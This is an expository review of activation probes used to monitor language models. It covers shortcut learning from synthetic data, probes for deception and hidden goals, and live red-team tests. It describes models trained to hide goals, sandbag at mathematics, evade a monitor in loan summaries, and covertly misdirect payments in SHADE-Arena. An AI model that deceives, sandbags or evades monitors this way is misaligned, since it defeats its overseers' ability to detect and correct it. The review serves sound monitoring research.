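Researchers usually train activation probes on conversations that a language model wrote, and often test them on such conversations too. One reason is that harmful conversations are rare, so if one in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer has to read about a million to find 100. Another reason is that privacy can rule out training on real data. The notes to a podcast episode, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, describe a monitor that the company Goodfire developed to detect personal data for Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer. Goodfire could not train it on real customers' personal data, so it used synthetic text, but the monitor had to work on real text in English and Japanese.

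Synthetic data are quick to make. GPT-4o wrote McKenzie and colleagues' training set in about three hours. Synthetic data also come labeled, because the researcher asks for either a harmful or a harmless conversation. But the two sets of conversations may differ in something besides harm, and the probe may learn that difference.

### How a probe learns the wrong thing

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the researcher's data but not in real traffic. Suppose a developer asks a language model to write 1,000 attacks and takes 1,000 harmless conversations from real traffic. A probe that only recognises the model's writing style would have an AUROC of 1, even on held-out examples from this dataset, because they contain the same shortcut. But it could miss every attack that a person wrote.

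A probe can also use the format of a prompt as a shortcut. In 2026, an auditor examined a probe that was meant to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored. Its AUROC was 1.00, but fell to 0.50, the same as guessing, when the auditor removed a single tag from the prompt. Removing a random passage of the same length barely changed the AUROC, which showed that the probe had learned to recognise the tag.

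### Evidence that synthetic training works

McKenzie and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts while generating the data. They had GPT-4o write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and kind of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and another teacher's students lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, keeping the two messages similar in tone, language and length. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7. About 8,000 messages remained after this step and the word filter described earlier.

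Even with these precautions, a word-counting classifier labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, so the wording gave strong clues to the label. The probes' AUROC was above 0.99 on unseen synthetic messages but averaged 0.916 on the six other datasets, where a low-stakes case outscored a high-stakes one more than eight times as often. At a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best text classifier, Llama-3.3-70B following written instructions, caught 55%.

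The probes' performance varied by dataset. The AUROC was 0.95 on chatbot conversations involving harmful requests and 0.90 on hostile prompts in several languages. Recall at a 1% FPR was low on every dataset except a set of medical transcripts. On social media posts about mental health, the probes did worse than nearly all the text classifiers and raised false alarms on short remarks without context, such as a question about a schedule. They also missed many high-stakes cases in ToolACE, a set of conversations in which a model uses tools. The stakes in these conversations could depend on the product. For example, quoting a stock price is routine for most chatbots, but not for one that serves traders.

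Checkervarty (2026) found the same weakness with a different monitored model and four other generators (*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*). His probes averaged AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on three of the same datasets but 0.82 on ToolACE, even though the generators had a description of the kinds of conversation in the test.

The result on unseen synthetic messages is weak evidence of how the probe will perform on other data, because those messages are so similar to the training set. McKenzie and colleagues compared word frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.02 for the unseen synthetic messages and between 0.82 and 2.50 for the six other datasets. A larger divergence did not always mean a lower AUROC. The multilingual prompts had the smallest divergence of the six, but the probe had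 a lower AUROC on them than on the chatbot conversations, which had a divergence of 1.77.

A classifier trained on word statistics alone did much worse than the probe on the six datasets, which is good evidence that the probe had learned more than vocabulary. Single words still misled it. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

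Real traffic would probably be harder than these six datasets. The researchers removed cases with middling stakes from both the training and test sets. An operator can't filter those cases out of real traffic, and low-stakes conversations near the boundary are the most likely to cause false alarms. ToolACE is also synthetic, and none of the other datasets is a sample of one product's live traffic.

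A small amount of data from the intended setting helped considerably. In their plain-language post, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97, better than the prompted 70B model. The synthetic data were still useful alongside the 256 real examples. But half of the added examples were high-stakes, and a developer who monitors for rare misuse may struggle to find even the 16 harmful examples needed for a set of 32. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a developer would have to read about 160,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 16.

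### Evidence that probes learn phrasing instead of harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for harmful requests mostly learn superficial patterns. They trained probes on the final-layer activations of seven open-weight models, using benign examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and harmful ones from one of two public datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested each probe on datasets it was not trained on.

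| Test data | Share classified correctly, across models and training sets |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the training collections | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly (benign) | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 0% to 30.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 0.4% to 43.4% |

These results use each classifier's default threshold, so a shift in scores could in principle explain the missed attacks. But in six of the seven models, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the benign Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts, which at that threshold is worse than flagging prompts at random. This may be because ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe could learn to treat instructions as harmless.

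Wang and colleagues ran three further tests to find out what the probes had learned:

- They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases, on the same data. Its accuracy on new prompts from the training collections was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless and kept the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests.
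- GPT-4o then reworded the harmless requests from two of the harmful collections. The probes now flagged at most 17% of them, although their meaning had not changed.

The second and third tests together are strong evidence that these probes relied on phrasing. The comparison with naive Bayes is weaker evidence, because the researchers report it only for familiar collections. It shows that word counts were enough to do well on those collections, but not that the probes relied on them. Probes on the models' first layer, where little processing has taken place, also classified 94% to 98% of familiar prompts correctly, so near-perfect accuracy on familiar prompts is not evidence of understanding.

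When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on both the benign and the harmful collections, so the experiments do not show that activations lack information about harm. The probes could separate the training examples without that information, because every benign example came from one collection and every harmful example from another, and any difference between the collections was enough. The training data also contained no harmless requests phrased like attacks. Schwarz's probes, described earlier, improved greatly once he trained them on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic.

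McKenzie and colleagues matched the two classes for topic and style, whereas Wang and colleagues used the unmatched collections common in earlier work. This may also be why McKenzie and colleagues got much better results on new data. The studies also differ in what the probes detect, how they combine tokens and how the researchers measured success, so we can't be sure how much of the gap comes from matching. Both support testing a probe on data from a source not used in its training.

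### Why more generated data may not help

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim used GPT-4o-mini to expand sets of one to ten real spam emails by generating new ones with a different structure. For the five best probes, doubling the number of spam emails in this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% FPR by 10.4 percentage points. Doubling the number of real spam emails helped about as much. Performance declined at ten or twenty times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and the researchers suspect that the probes had begun to learn the generator's style.

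The best amount of generated data is uncertain. On average across all 13 probe designs, tripling the number of spam emails worked better than doubling it, and one family of probes was still improving at a twentyfold increase. The experiment covered only spam, which a language model can easily recognise and write. A generator may do worse with a rare kind of misuse that hardly appears in its training data.

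Harmless examples are plentiful, and Tyagi and Heimersheim found that using them usually helps. With at most ten real spam emails, training on 1,750 ordinary emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails raised recall at a 1% FPR by 9.3 points. The gain was 3.4 points in a second task, detecting dishonest answers. However, combining real harmless examples with mostly generated harmful ones lets the probe use the shortcut described earlier, telling generated text from real text. Having the same generator rewrite some of the harmless examples would make that shortcut less useful.

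Checkervarty compared real and generated training data more directly by training probes on each to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions, then testing them on 14 datasets. Probes trained on real examples of the same kind as the test set reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on generated examples of that kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as he added more examples. In one case, where Llama-3.3-70B wrote examples of following instructions from a general description of the task, the average AUROC fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590.

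The best generator also depended on the task. With detailed prompts and 590 examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's data gave an AUROC of 0.932 for following instructions, while Nemotron-3-Ultra's gave only 0.710. For harmful replies, the two were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.905. Developers therefore can't assume that a generator that works well for one task will work well for another.

Synthetic test sets can also exaggerate how well a probe generalises. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the other kinds, first with generated examples and then with real ones.

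| Target of the probe | Median AUROC on other kinds, generated | Median AUROC on other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Testing on the generated examples ranked the three targets correctly but overstated the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.21. Conversations that one model writes on different subjects may be more alike than real conversations on those subjects.

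### Synthetic, vendor and deployment data compared

Alfano and colleagues make the most direct comparison because they tested one monitor with the same fixed thresholds on all their data sources. The table shows results for the Iris Cyber Probe at the threshold that flagged 1% of benign validation sessions, and the last column shows recall at the 5% threshold. The synthetic sessions came from the company's own automated attacks, and Gray Swan and Handshake are outside vendors.

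| Source | Test sessions | Harmful sessions caught (1% setting) | Benign sessions flagged (1% setting) | Harmful sessions caught (5% setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2,145 | 92.1% | 0.21% | 97.8% |
| Deployment | 3,277 | 72.7% | 1.32% | 92.5% |
| Gray Swan | 431 | 77.0% | 1.75% | 89.8% |
| Handshake | 429 | 93.2% | 3.61% | 98.1% |

Testing only on synthetic sessions would have overstated the probe's accuracy. On deployment data, the probe missed 27% of harmful sessions, compared with 8% on synthetic data, and flagged about six times as many benign ones. Changing the threshold could not fix both errors, because the probe separates harmful from benign sessions less accurately on deployment data. Performance fell much less at the 5% false-positive setting, so how well synthetic results carry over depends on how low a false-positive rate the operator needs.

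These results come from a probe trained partly on deployment and vendor sessions. To see what those sessions contributed, Alfano and colleagues also trained a probe on synthetic sessions alone, using about the same number of labelled passages. On deployment and vendor sessions, the synthetic-only probe had a partial AUROC up to a 10% FPR (rescaled) of 0.698, compared with 0.836 for a probe trained on the mixture. Average recall over that range was about 43% and 69%, respectively.

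The probe trained only on synthetic data scored higher than the other probe on synthetic test sessions (0.937 versus 0.930), but it was far worse on deployment and vendor data. A developer who had only synthetic test data would therefore have chosen that probe.

Training a probe on simulated tool results made little difference to its performance. In some synthetic sessions, a language model invented the results of the agent's commands, while in others the commands ran in an isolated computer environment. On the sessions with real execution, a probe trained on simulated results had a partial AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.903 for a probe trained on real execution. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.025 to 0.001, so there may be no loss. Changing the model that produced the sessions mattered slightly more in one direction. On sessions by Reflection AI's Beam, a probe trained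 on DeepSeek V4.1's sessions scored 0.897, while one trained on Beam's own sessions scored 0.926.

Simulation is therefore a reasonable way to cover tools that are difficult to set up. The much larger performance loss on deployment and vendor data probably comes from what users ask for and how they ask, which an automated campaign can only approximate.

### Building a test set

A developer can combine these controls in the following order:

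1. List the kinds of conversation that the product receives, both harmful and harmless, and generate examples of each kind separately. A general request for "harmful conversations" may leave out whole kinds.
2. Have the same generator write harmful and harmless cases in matched pairs, with the same topic, tone, length and format. Keep both members of a pair, and any rewritten versions, on the same side of the split between training and test data.
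3. Use several generators, and reserve at least one of them for testing.
4. Train a word-only classifier on the same training data, and test it everywhere that the probe is tested.
5. Add hard negatives, including harmless requests phrased like attacks. Also reword harmful requests so that they look like ordinary ones.
6. Remove tags, system prompts and other fixed pieces of text one at a time, and check whether the scores collapse.
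7. Hold back a sample of real conversations, and use it only after fixing the probe and its threshold.

Matched pairs test whether a probe can make the right distinction, but they don't measure how often it will raise a false alarm on real traffic, because half of the cases are harmful and the harmless half is much closer to an attack than ordinary traffic is. Checkervarty used the strictest form of matching for most of his harmful-reply data, pairing each user message with one harmful reply and one harmless one. A probe that used only the topic would get an AUROC of 0.5 on these pairs.

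Comparing the probe with the word-only classifier is most informative on text from new sources. If both have an AUROC of 0.99 on test data from the generator that produced the training data, the test was too easy to tell them apart. If the probe scores much higher on text from a reserved generator and on real conversations, as it did in McKenzie and colleagues' results, it has learned something beyond vocabulary. The developer should also compare the two at the same low false-positive rate, and check how often the probe flags harmless text from each generator. A probe that flags one generator's harmless text much more often than the others' may have learned that generator's style.

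Harmless conversations are easy to collect from real traffic, and by the earlier arithmetic, at least 299 are needed to claim a false-positive rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Harmful conversations are harder to collect. Taking them from the monitor's own alarms would make its measured recall 100% by construction, so they have to come from elsewhere, such as user reports, investigations of banned accounts or an unrelated monitor. Each of these sources also misses some kinds of harm, so it helps to use more than one.

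A few dozen real attacks can reveal a large gap between a probe's recall on synthetic data and its recall on real traffic. If a probe catches 36 of 50 real attacks (72%), the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 58% to 84%. That is enough to reject a figure of 92% from synthetic data. The 20-point difference is about the size of the loss that Alfano and colleagues found on deployment data. The labels in this sample also need checking. Alfano and colleagues looked at passages from harmful sessions that their probe had flagged but that had been automatically labeled benign, and many appeared to be harmful.

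The same few attacks would also be valuable for training, and cross-validation lets the developer use them for both training and evaluation. The developer divides the real cases into five groups, trains five probes that each leave out one group, and scores every case with the probe that was not trained on it. Related cases must stay in the same group. The result describes the training method more than the final probe. If real harmful cases rank almost as well as synthetic ones but the false-positive rate is off target, setting a new threshold on real benign traffic should be enough. If they rank much worse, the developer needs more training examples of the kinds that the probe missed.

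## On-policy and off-policy test sets, and the problem of labelling deception

A probe trained on off-policy lies, which someone other than the model wrote, may learn to detect false statements instead of an intention to deceive. Suppose that an AI agent deletes a customer's file by mistake, and the customer asks whether it deleted anything. A researcher can create an example of a lie by typing "No" as the agent's reply and running the conversation through the model. The model's activations may reflect that the reply is false, even if the model would have admitted the deletion in its own reply. A model that writes "No" on its own may also have an aim, such as avoiding blame, and its activations may reflect that aim before the false word appears. A probe that has learned to detect only false statements could raise a false alarm when a model quotes a customer's mistake in order to correct it,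 and miss a model that misleads by saying only true things.

A frozen model computes the same activations from the same tokens, whether the model or a researcher wrote them. Authorship matters because it changes which examples end up in the dataset. A researcher writing the replies (off-policy text) can put a lie into any conversation, including one where the model was about to tell the truth. When the model writes its own replies (on-policy text), it lies mostly where its activations already made a lie likely.

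### Who wrote the text, and who asked for the lie

Whether the monitored model wrote a response is a separate question from whether anyone told it to misbehave. If a system prompt orders a model to lie and the model complies, the lie is on-policy but instructed. In Zhang and colleagues' test of dishonest agents, the lies were uninstructed but off-policy, because the probe read a different model's activations. Developers can also train a model to keep a secret and deny it, in which case the lie is deliberately induced even though the prompt contains no instruction to lie. In deployment, a monitor has to catch lies that the monitored model writes and that nobody asked for, which are the hardest to collect.

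On-policy tests can use replayed transcripts instead of live runs. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* that monitors performed almost identically on live computations and on an exact replay of the same tokens. The replay has to include everything in the model's context, such as the system prompt and any hidden reasoning.

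They also measured how much worse a monitor performs when the replay is inexact. Four open-weight models read anecdotes from an online forum and judged whether the writer was in the wrong, after a user hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers checked this by running the model without the hint, so the labels required no judgement about beliefs or motives. They trained separate monitors on the original conversations and on three altered versions, all of which kept the model's original answer.

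| What the monitor read | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Same text pasted into a single message | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| User's message paraphrased | 0.87 to 0.91 |

The original conversations beat the best altered version by at most 0.014 on this task and a second one with a coding agent. The advantage was often larger for anecdotes where a paraphrase changed whether the hint mattered, so the exact computations seem most useful when the model's behavior is sensitive to wording.

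Oldfield and colleagues call the overall advantage modest, but it could matter at a low false-positive rate. In the equal-spread normal model used earlier, an increase in AUROC from 0.956 to 0.970 raises recall at a 1% FPR from about 53% to 63%. The answers in every version came from the monitored model, so the study doesn't show that other people's lies can replace a model's own.

### Training on instructed pairs

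In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on off-policy data and tested them on-policy. In each pair of training examples, one prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers supplied the same factual statement as the reply to both, such as one about the size of blue whales. They left out its last five tokens, so the probe's input did not show whether the statement was true. Since the replies were identical, only the effect of the instruction could separate the two classes.

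The tests used the model's own responses in richer situations, including simulated insider trading and deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. The AUROC was above 0.96 on such datasets, and the reported recall was at least 96% with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scored each response by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all responses. When they set the threshold using whole-response scores instead, recall fell to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, so it flagged more than 1% of chat responses. This may be because short responses contribute few tokens to the pool, so their high scores barely affect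 the threshold but still cause false alarms.

Even the corrected figure depends on an easy benign set. The chat responses are answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which rarely give a model a reason to lie or ask it to speak for a company. A threshold that flags 1% of them may flag a much larger share of honest answers given under pressure. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained a probe with the same instruction pair on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model. The probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, who had been asked whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes.

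The probe did worst on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know. Its AUROC there was 0.374, so honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than lies. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

### Whether one probe can cover every kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and choices of tokens to find out what determines a probe's performance. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 2.7%. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent. But they could instead be detecting the instruction itself, a problem that *The Truth Was Never Gone* found in similar probes.

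Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and bluffing. Across ten test sets, the default probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe they could select in advance had 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised the mean to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results.

A fairer test used synthetic conversations in which the kind of deception was known beforehand. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best probes in only 8. Some of the 16 kinds may not be distinct inside the model, since the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies gave very similar scores. An operator should therefore test probes on the kind of deception that matters, rather than assume that the probe named after it will detect it best.

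### Why confident labels are missing

Smith and colleagues argue that the labels in such tests are doubtful. They borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes, and only this kind of deception is strategic. To tell a habit from a strategy, an observer has to change the circumstances. For example, a dog that keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it is probably acting from habit.

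The same ambiguity arises with a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to evade the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

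Role-play causes a second problem. In one MASK scenario, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied but surrounded the lie with stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such a prompt, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. The question itself may have led the model to consider whether the scene was real. The insider-trading test has the same weakness, because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and lies to a fictional boss.

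A false answer can also be an attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of another test, the user says the correct answer to a biology question will help build a bioweapon and demands a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. A model that wanted to deceive the user would have left out the explanation, although Smith and colleagues note that a weak model might want to deceive but be unable to suppress it.

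Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, and in MASK scenarios a simple request to stop role-playing almost always got it to identify as Gemini again. Under the first prompt, "I am Qwen" may be a sincere mistake. In that case, a researcher who labelled it a lie because Gemini knows its identity elsewhere would penalise a probe for correctly classifying the statement as honest.

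### Detecting known falsehoods instead of intentions

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. One is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, rather than for intent to deceive. This avoids the question of motive, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and it is still unclear whether a fictional character's false statement counts.

*Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, follows this approach. It accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief:

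- The conversation contains clear evidence for the fact, such as the result of a tool call.
- The model states the fact reliably once the researchers remove a pressure or incentive to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well on its training data without learning the fact.

With the first kind, anyone can identify the falsehood from the transcript, whichever model reads it. Almost all of the 163,016 transcripts in the FIBS training set are of this kind. Most consist of an existing conversation followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. The first answer and the reply can each be true or false, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting that the first answer was wrong. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are incorrect. For nearly all the monitored models, the whole training set is off-policy.

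The tests use the same format. The researchers add a question to the model's own transcript, supply "Yes" and "No" as replies, and subtract one probe score from the other. The model wrote the transcript but not the replies, so the text that the probe scores is off-policy. The probe therefore only has to detect that a denial would be false, which may be why training on text the model did not write works so well here.

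The largest tests involve agents with a hidden task. In one example from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of sabotage by agents, a user asks an agent to repay friends for a holiday, and the agent also sends $5,000 to a stranger and labels the payment as resort fees. At a 1% false-positive rate per step, the best probe flagged 73% of the steps from the first harmful action onward for Qwen3.5-397B, 65% for Kimi K3 and 46% for Nemotron-3 Ultra. Qwen3.5-397B flagged 30% when given its own transcripts as text without the reasoning.

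These rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set the thresholds on the test data and the best probe design differed between models. The Qwen agent's runs also averaged about 31 steps, so if errors were independent, about 27% of honest runs would have at least one false alarm. But the probe also has several chances to detect a harmful run, so it could catch well over 73% of those runs.

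The actions were on-policy, but the system prompt instructed the agent to pursue the side task secretly and added that "we are using you to evaluate our safety systems". An agent that believes it is helping with a safety test is not a clear example of strategic deception. The probes can still clearly detect that an agent did something the user hadn't requested, which is useful whatever the motive.

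The multiple-choice test with misleading hints has no such instruction, but its labels are still open to doubt. In a published example, Qwen3.5-397B reasoned that it should accept the answer key as true for the exercise, so it may have been following what it took to be an instruction. Adding the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" partly avoids this problem, because "Yes" is then false regardless of why the model followed the key.

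### Labels from reasoning and from training

A second workaround is to label deception from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes "I should deny this", there is little doubt that it intends to deceive. But Smith and colleagues point out that this method labels all deception missing from the chain of thought as honest, so it can't show whether a probe detects deception the model doesn't write about. More capable models may also deceive without writing down a plan.

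A third approach is to train a known secret into a model. But training directly shapes what a model says, not necessarily what it believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it or might only be repeating a learned response. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models built for deception research and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

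They then built 13 models of their own and checked the beliefs in two ways. They kept only conversations in which the chain of thought mentioned the secret, and they tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks that depended on it. For example, a model that secretly believes the user is a woman should use feminine forms when translating into French the user's account of a trip to the bakery. The models based on Qwen 3.6 behaved as expected in 78% of such gender tests. Models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new mathematics questions.

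Detectors that worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. For the instructed-pair probe, median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which puts its recall about 4 percentage points above its false-positive rate. The same measure fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?"

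Both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold, which the researchers had set on Alpaca responses. A better threshold would not have made either probe usable at a low false-positive rate. In the equal-spread model, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.75 catches about 9% of lies at a 1% FPR.

A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Its advantage is partly artificial, because the researchers selected lies that the chain of thought revealed. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, since researchers must detect a lie by some other method before they can prove that the model is lying. The test therefore contains only lies that some method can detect.

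### Hidden goals at a 2% false-positive rate

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested FIBS-trained probes on seven of these models and one of their own. Each model answered questions about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and the truth from another. The researchers removed the chain of thought before running the probe on the conversation. They compared the probe with a simple self-report score, computed by asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

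| Hidden behavior | Probe AUROC | Probe recall at 2% FPR | Self-report recall at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers some customers to one cloud provider | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Avoids help that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
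| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at mathematics | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |
| Median | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

The probe's median AUROC of 0.91 is much better than the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported, though the questions and honest answers also differed. At a 2% false-positive rate, it missed most lies in six of the eight models and half in a seventh. AUROC was again a poor guide to recall. The probe caught 17% of the self-promoting model's lies, where its AUROC was 0.90, but 48% of the lies of the model that assumes the user is female, where its AUROC was 0.81. The self-report score did about as well overall and needed no training. Both methods might stop working if a developer's training also taught the model to confidently deny lying.

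The probe did poorly on the mathematics model, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when they had the model answer a mathematics question badly before asking. But Cooney and colleagues had found that this type of model reasoned about underperforming on nearly all new mathematics questions, and the chain of thought mentioned the goal in every response counted as a lie. The bad answer also put evidence of the behavior into the conversation, which made the denial easier to recognise as false. Without an independent measure of belief, it is hard to say whether the probe or the label was wrong.

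The cloud-provider model shows how much a belief can depend on context. It steers customers to the provider only when the system prompt places them on the enterprise tier. On the free tier, the probe flagged 2% of the model's denials, which are arguably true there. An audit that tested the model only on the free tier would find nothing wrong, even with a perfect lie detector.

### Deception in ordinary models, and hoping that probes generalise

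A fourth workaround is to study deception that nobody set up. This helps because an agent's actions can contradict its words, as when it deletes a file and denies doing so. However, Smith and colleagues note that natural cases have many possible explanations and that current models may not deceive strategically in ordinary use at all.

The FIBS study includes a natural case, in which models developed in China answer politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model, the probes separated deceptive from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the answers, and the test used only those it judged most clearly deceptive or truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of them. For some models, the truthful answers came from only a handful of questions, so a probe could partly have been separating answers by topic. The models sometimes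 answered truthfully, which suggests that they knew the truth, but their false answers could still be reflexes learned in training.

The last workaround is to train on simple lies and hope that the probe generalises. FIBS makes this more plausible, because probes trained mostly on artificial, off-policy falsehoods worked on agents' own transcripts and on some hidden goals. But nobody has yet tested whether such probes generalise to confirmed strategic deception, so Smith and colleagues' objection still stands.

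The 2026 studies better answer the narrower question of whether a probe can recognise a denial that the model has good reason to know is false. Probes often can, although their recall at a low false-positive rate varies widely. This is enough to help an auditor decide where to look, but not to fulfil what Cooney and colleagues call the strong hope of supporting claims such as a 95% probability that a model has no particular goal.

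### Why misuse is easier to label

A reader can usually label misuse from the text, because a request for working ransomware is harmful whatever the model believes about it. It also matters less who wrote the text, since a monitor that screens requests reads users' writing in deployment too. For the model's own part of a session, Alfano and colleagues found only a small drop in performance when they trained their cyber probe on another model's sessions.

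Telling a security test from an attack that uses the same words requires knowing whether the user has permission. An investigator can sometimes check this with the user's employer or in the account's history, but no comparable record exists of what a model believed.

An evaluation of a deception monitor should therefore report recall separately for each kind of evidence about what the model believed, and for instructed, trained and spontaneous lies. The benign set should include honest answers given under the same pressures, true denials of the same accusations, and fiction. Labelling these cases doesn't require proof that a model lied, so an operator can measure the false-positive rate on them even when recall is unknown.

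## Tests against attackers who adapt

Most of the tests described so far use harmful cases that stay the same whatever the monitor does, whereas an adaptive attacker changes them. Researchers use three kinds of test, which differ in how much the attacker can learn about the monitor:

- In a fixed-set test, researchers collect or generate attacks beforehand, run the monitor on them once, and report the share it missed.
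- In a replay, researchers take recorded attacks on the same model without the monitor and count how many of the successful ones the monitor would have flagged.
- In a live test, people or automated attackers work against the defended system. They see at least whether each attempt succeeded and can change the next one.

Fixed sets and replays are easy to repeat, so they suit comparisons between designs, but only a live test can show how much effort it takes to beat the monitor. Kramár and colleagues call one of their test sets "adaptive red teaming", but it is a fixed set by the definitions above, because in the final version a language model writes each attack in a single try, without learning how the monitor responded.

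### What a report has to state

A claim that no attacker succeeded means little unless the report states what access, feedback and budget the attackers had, what counted as success, and how much benign traffic the defence refused at the settings tested.

Live tests vary widely in the access and feedback they give attackers, so the same number of attempts can put different pressure on a defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a bounty programme on an early version of Anthropic's defence, which used text classifiers and no probes. They described the system's architecture to participants and, for most of the programme, told them which of their submitted answers had passed and allowed one retry. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), which tests a monitor that links activity across sessions, gave red-teamers far more information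 and control. A dashboard let them clear the system's memory and showed them harmfulness scores and whether the system would block each request, so they could tell whether the monitor or the model itself had stopped an attempt.

A report can state the attackers' budget in people, hours, attempts or money, but the hours are usually estimated. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and counted 183 as active. They estimated 4,720 hours of work from usage logs, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warned that relying on self-reported hours may have made the estimate too high.

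The definition of success should cover the whole attack. *GreyZone* (2026), which evaluates automated attack services on AI agents, warns that an attack may still succeed after the agent first refuses, and that progress toward the attacker's goal is not the same as success. In one case, a banking assistant selected an unauthorized payee and asked for confirmation. The attack would have counted as a success only if the payment had gone through.

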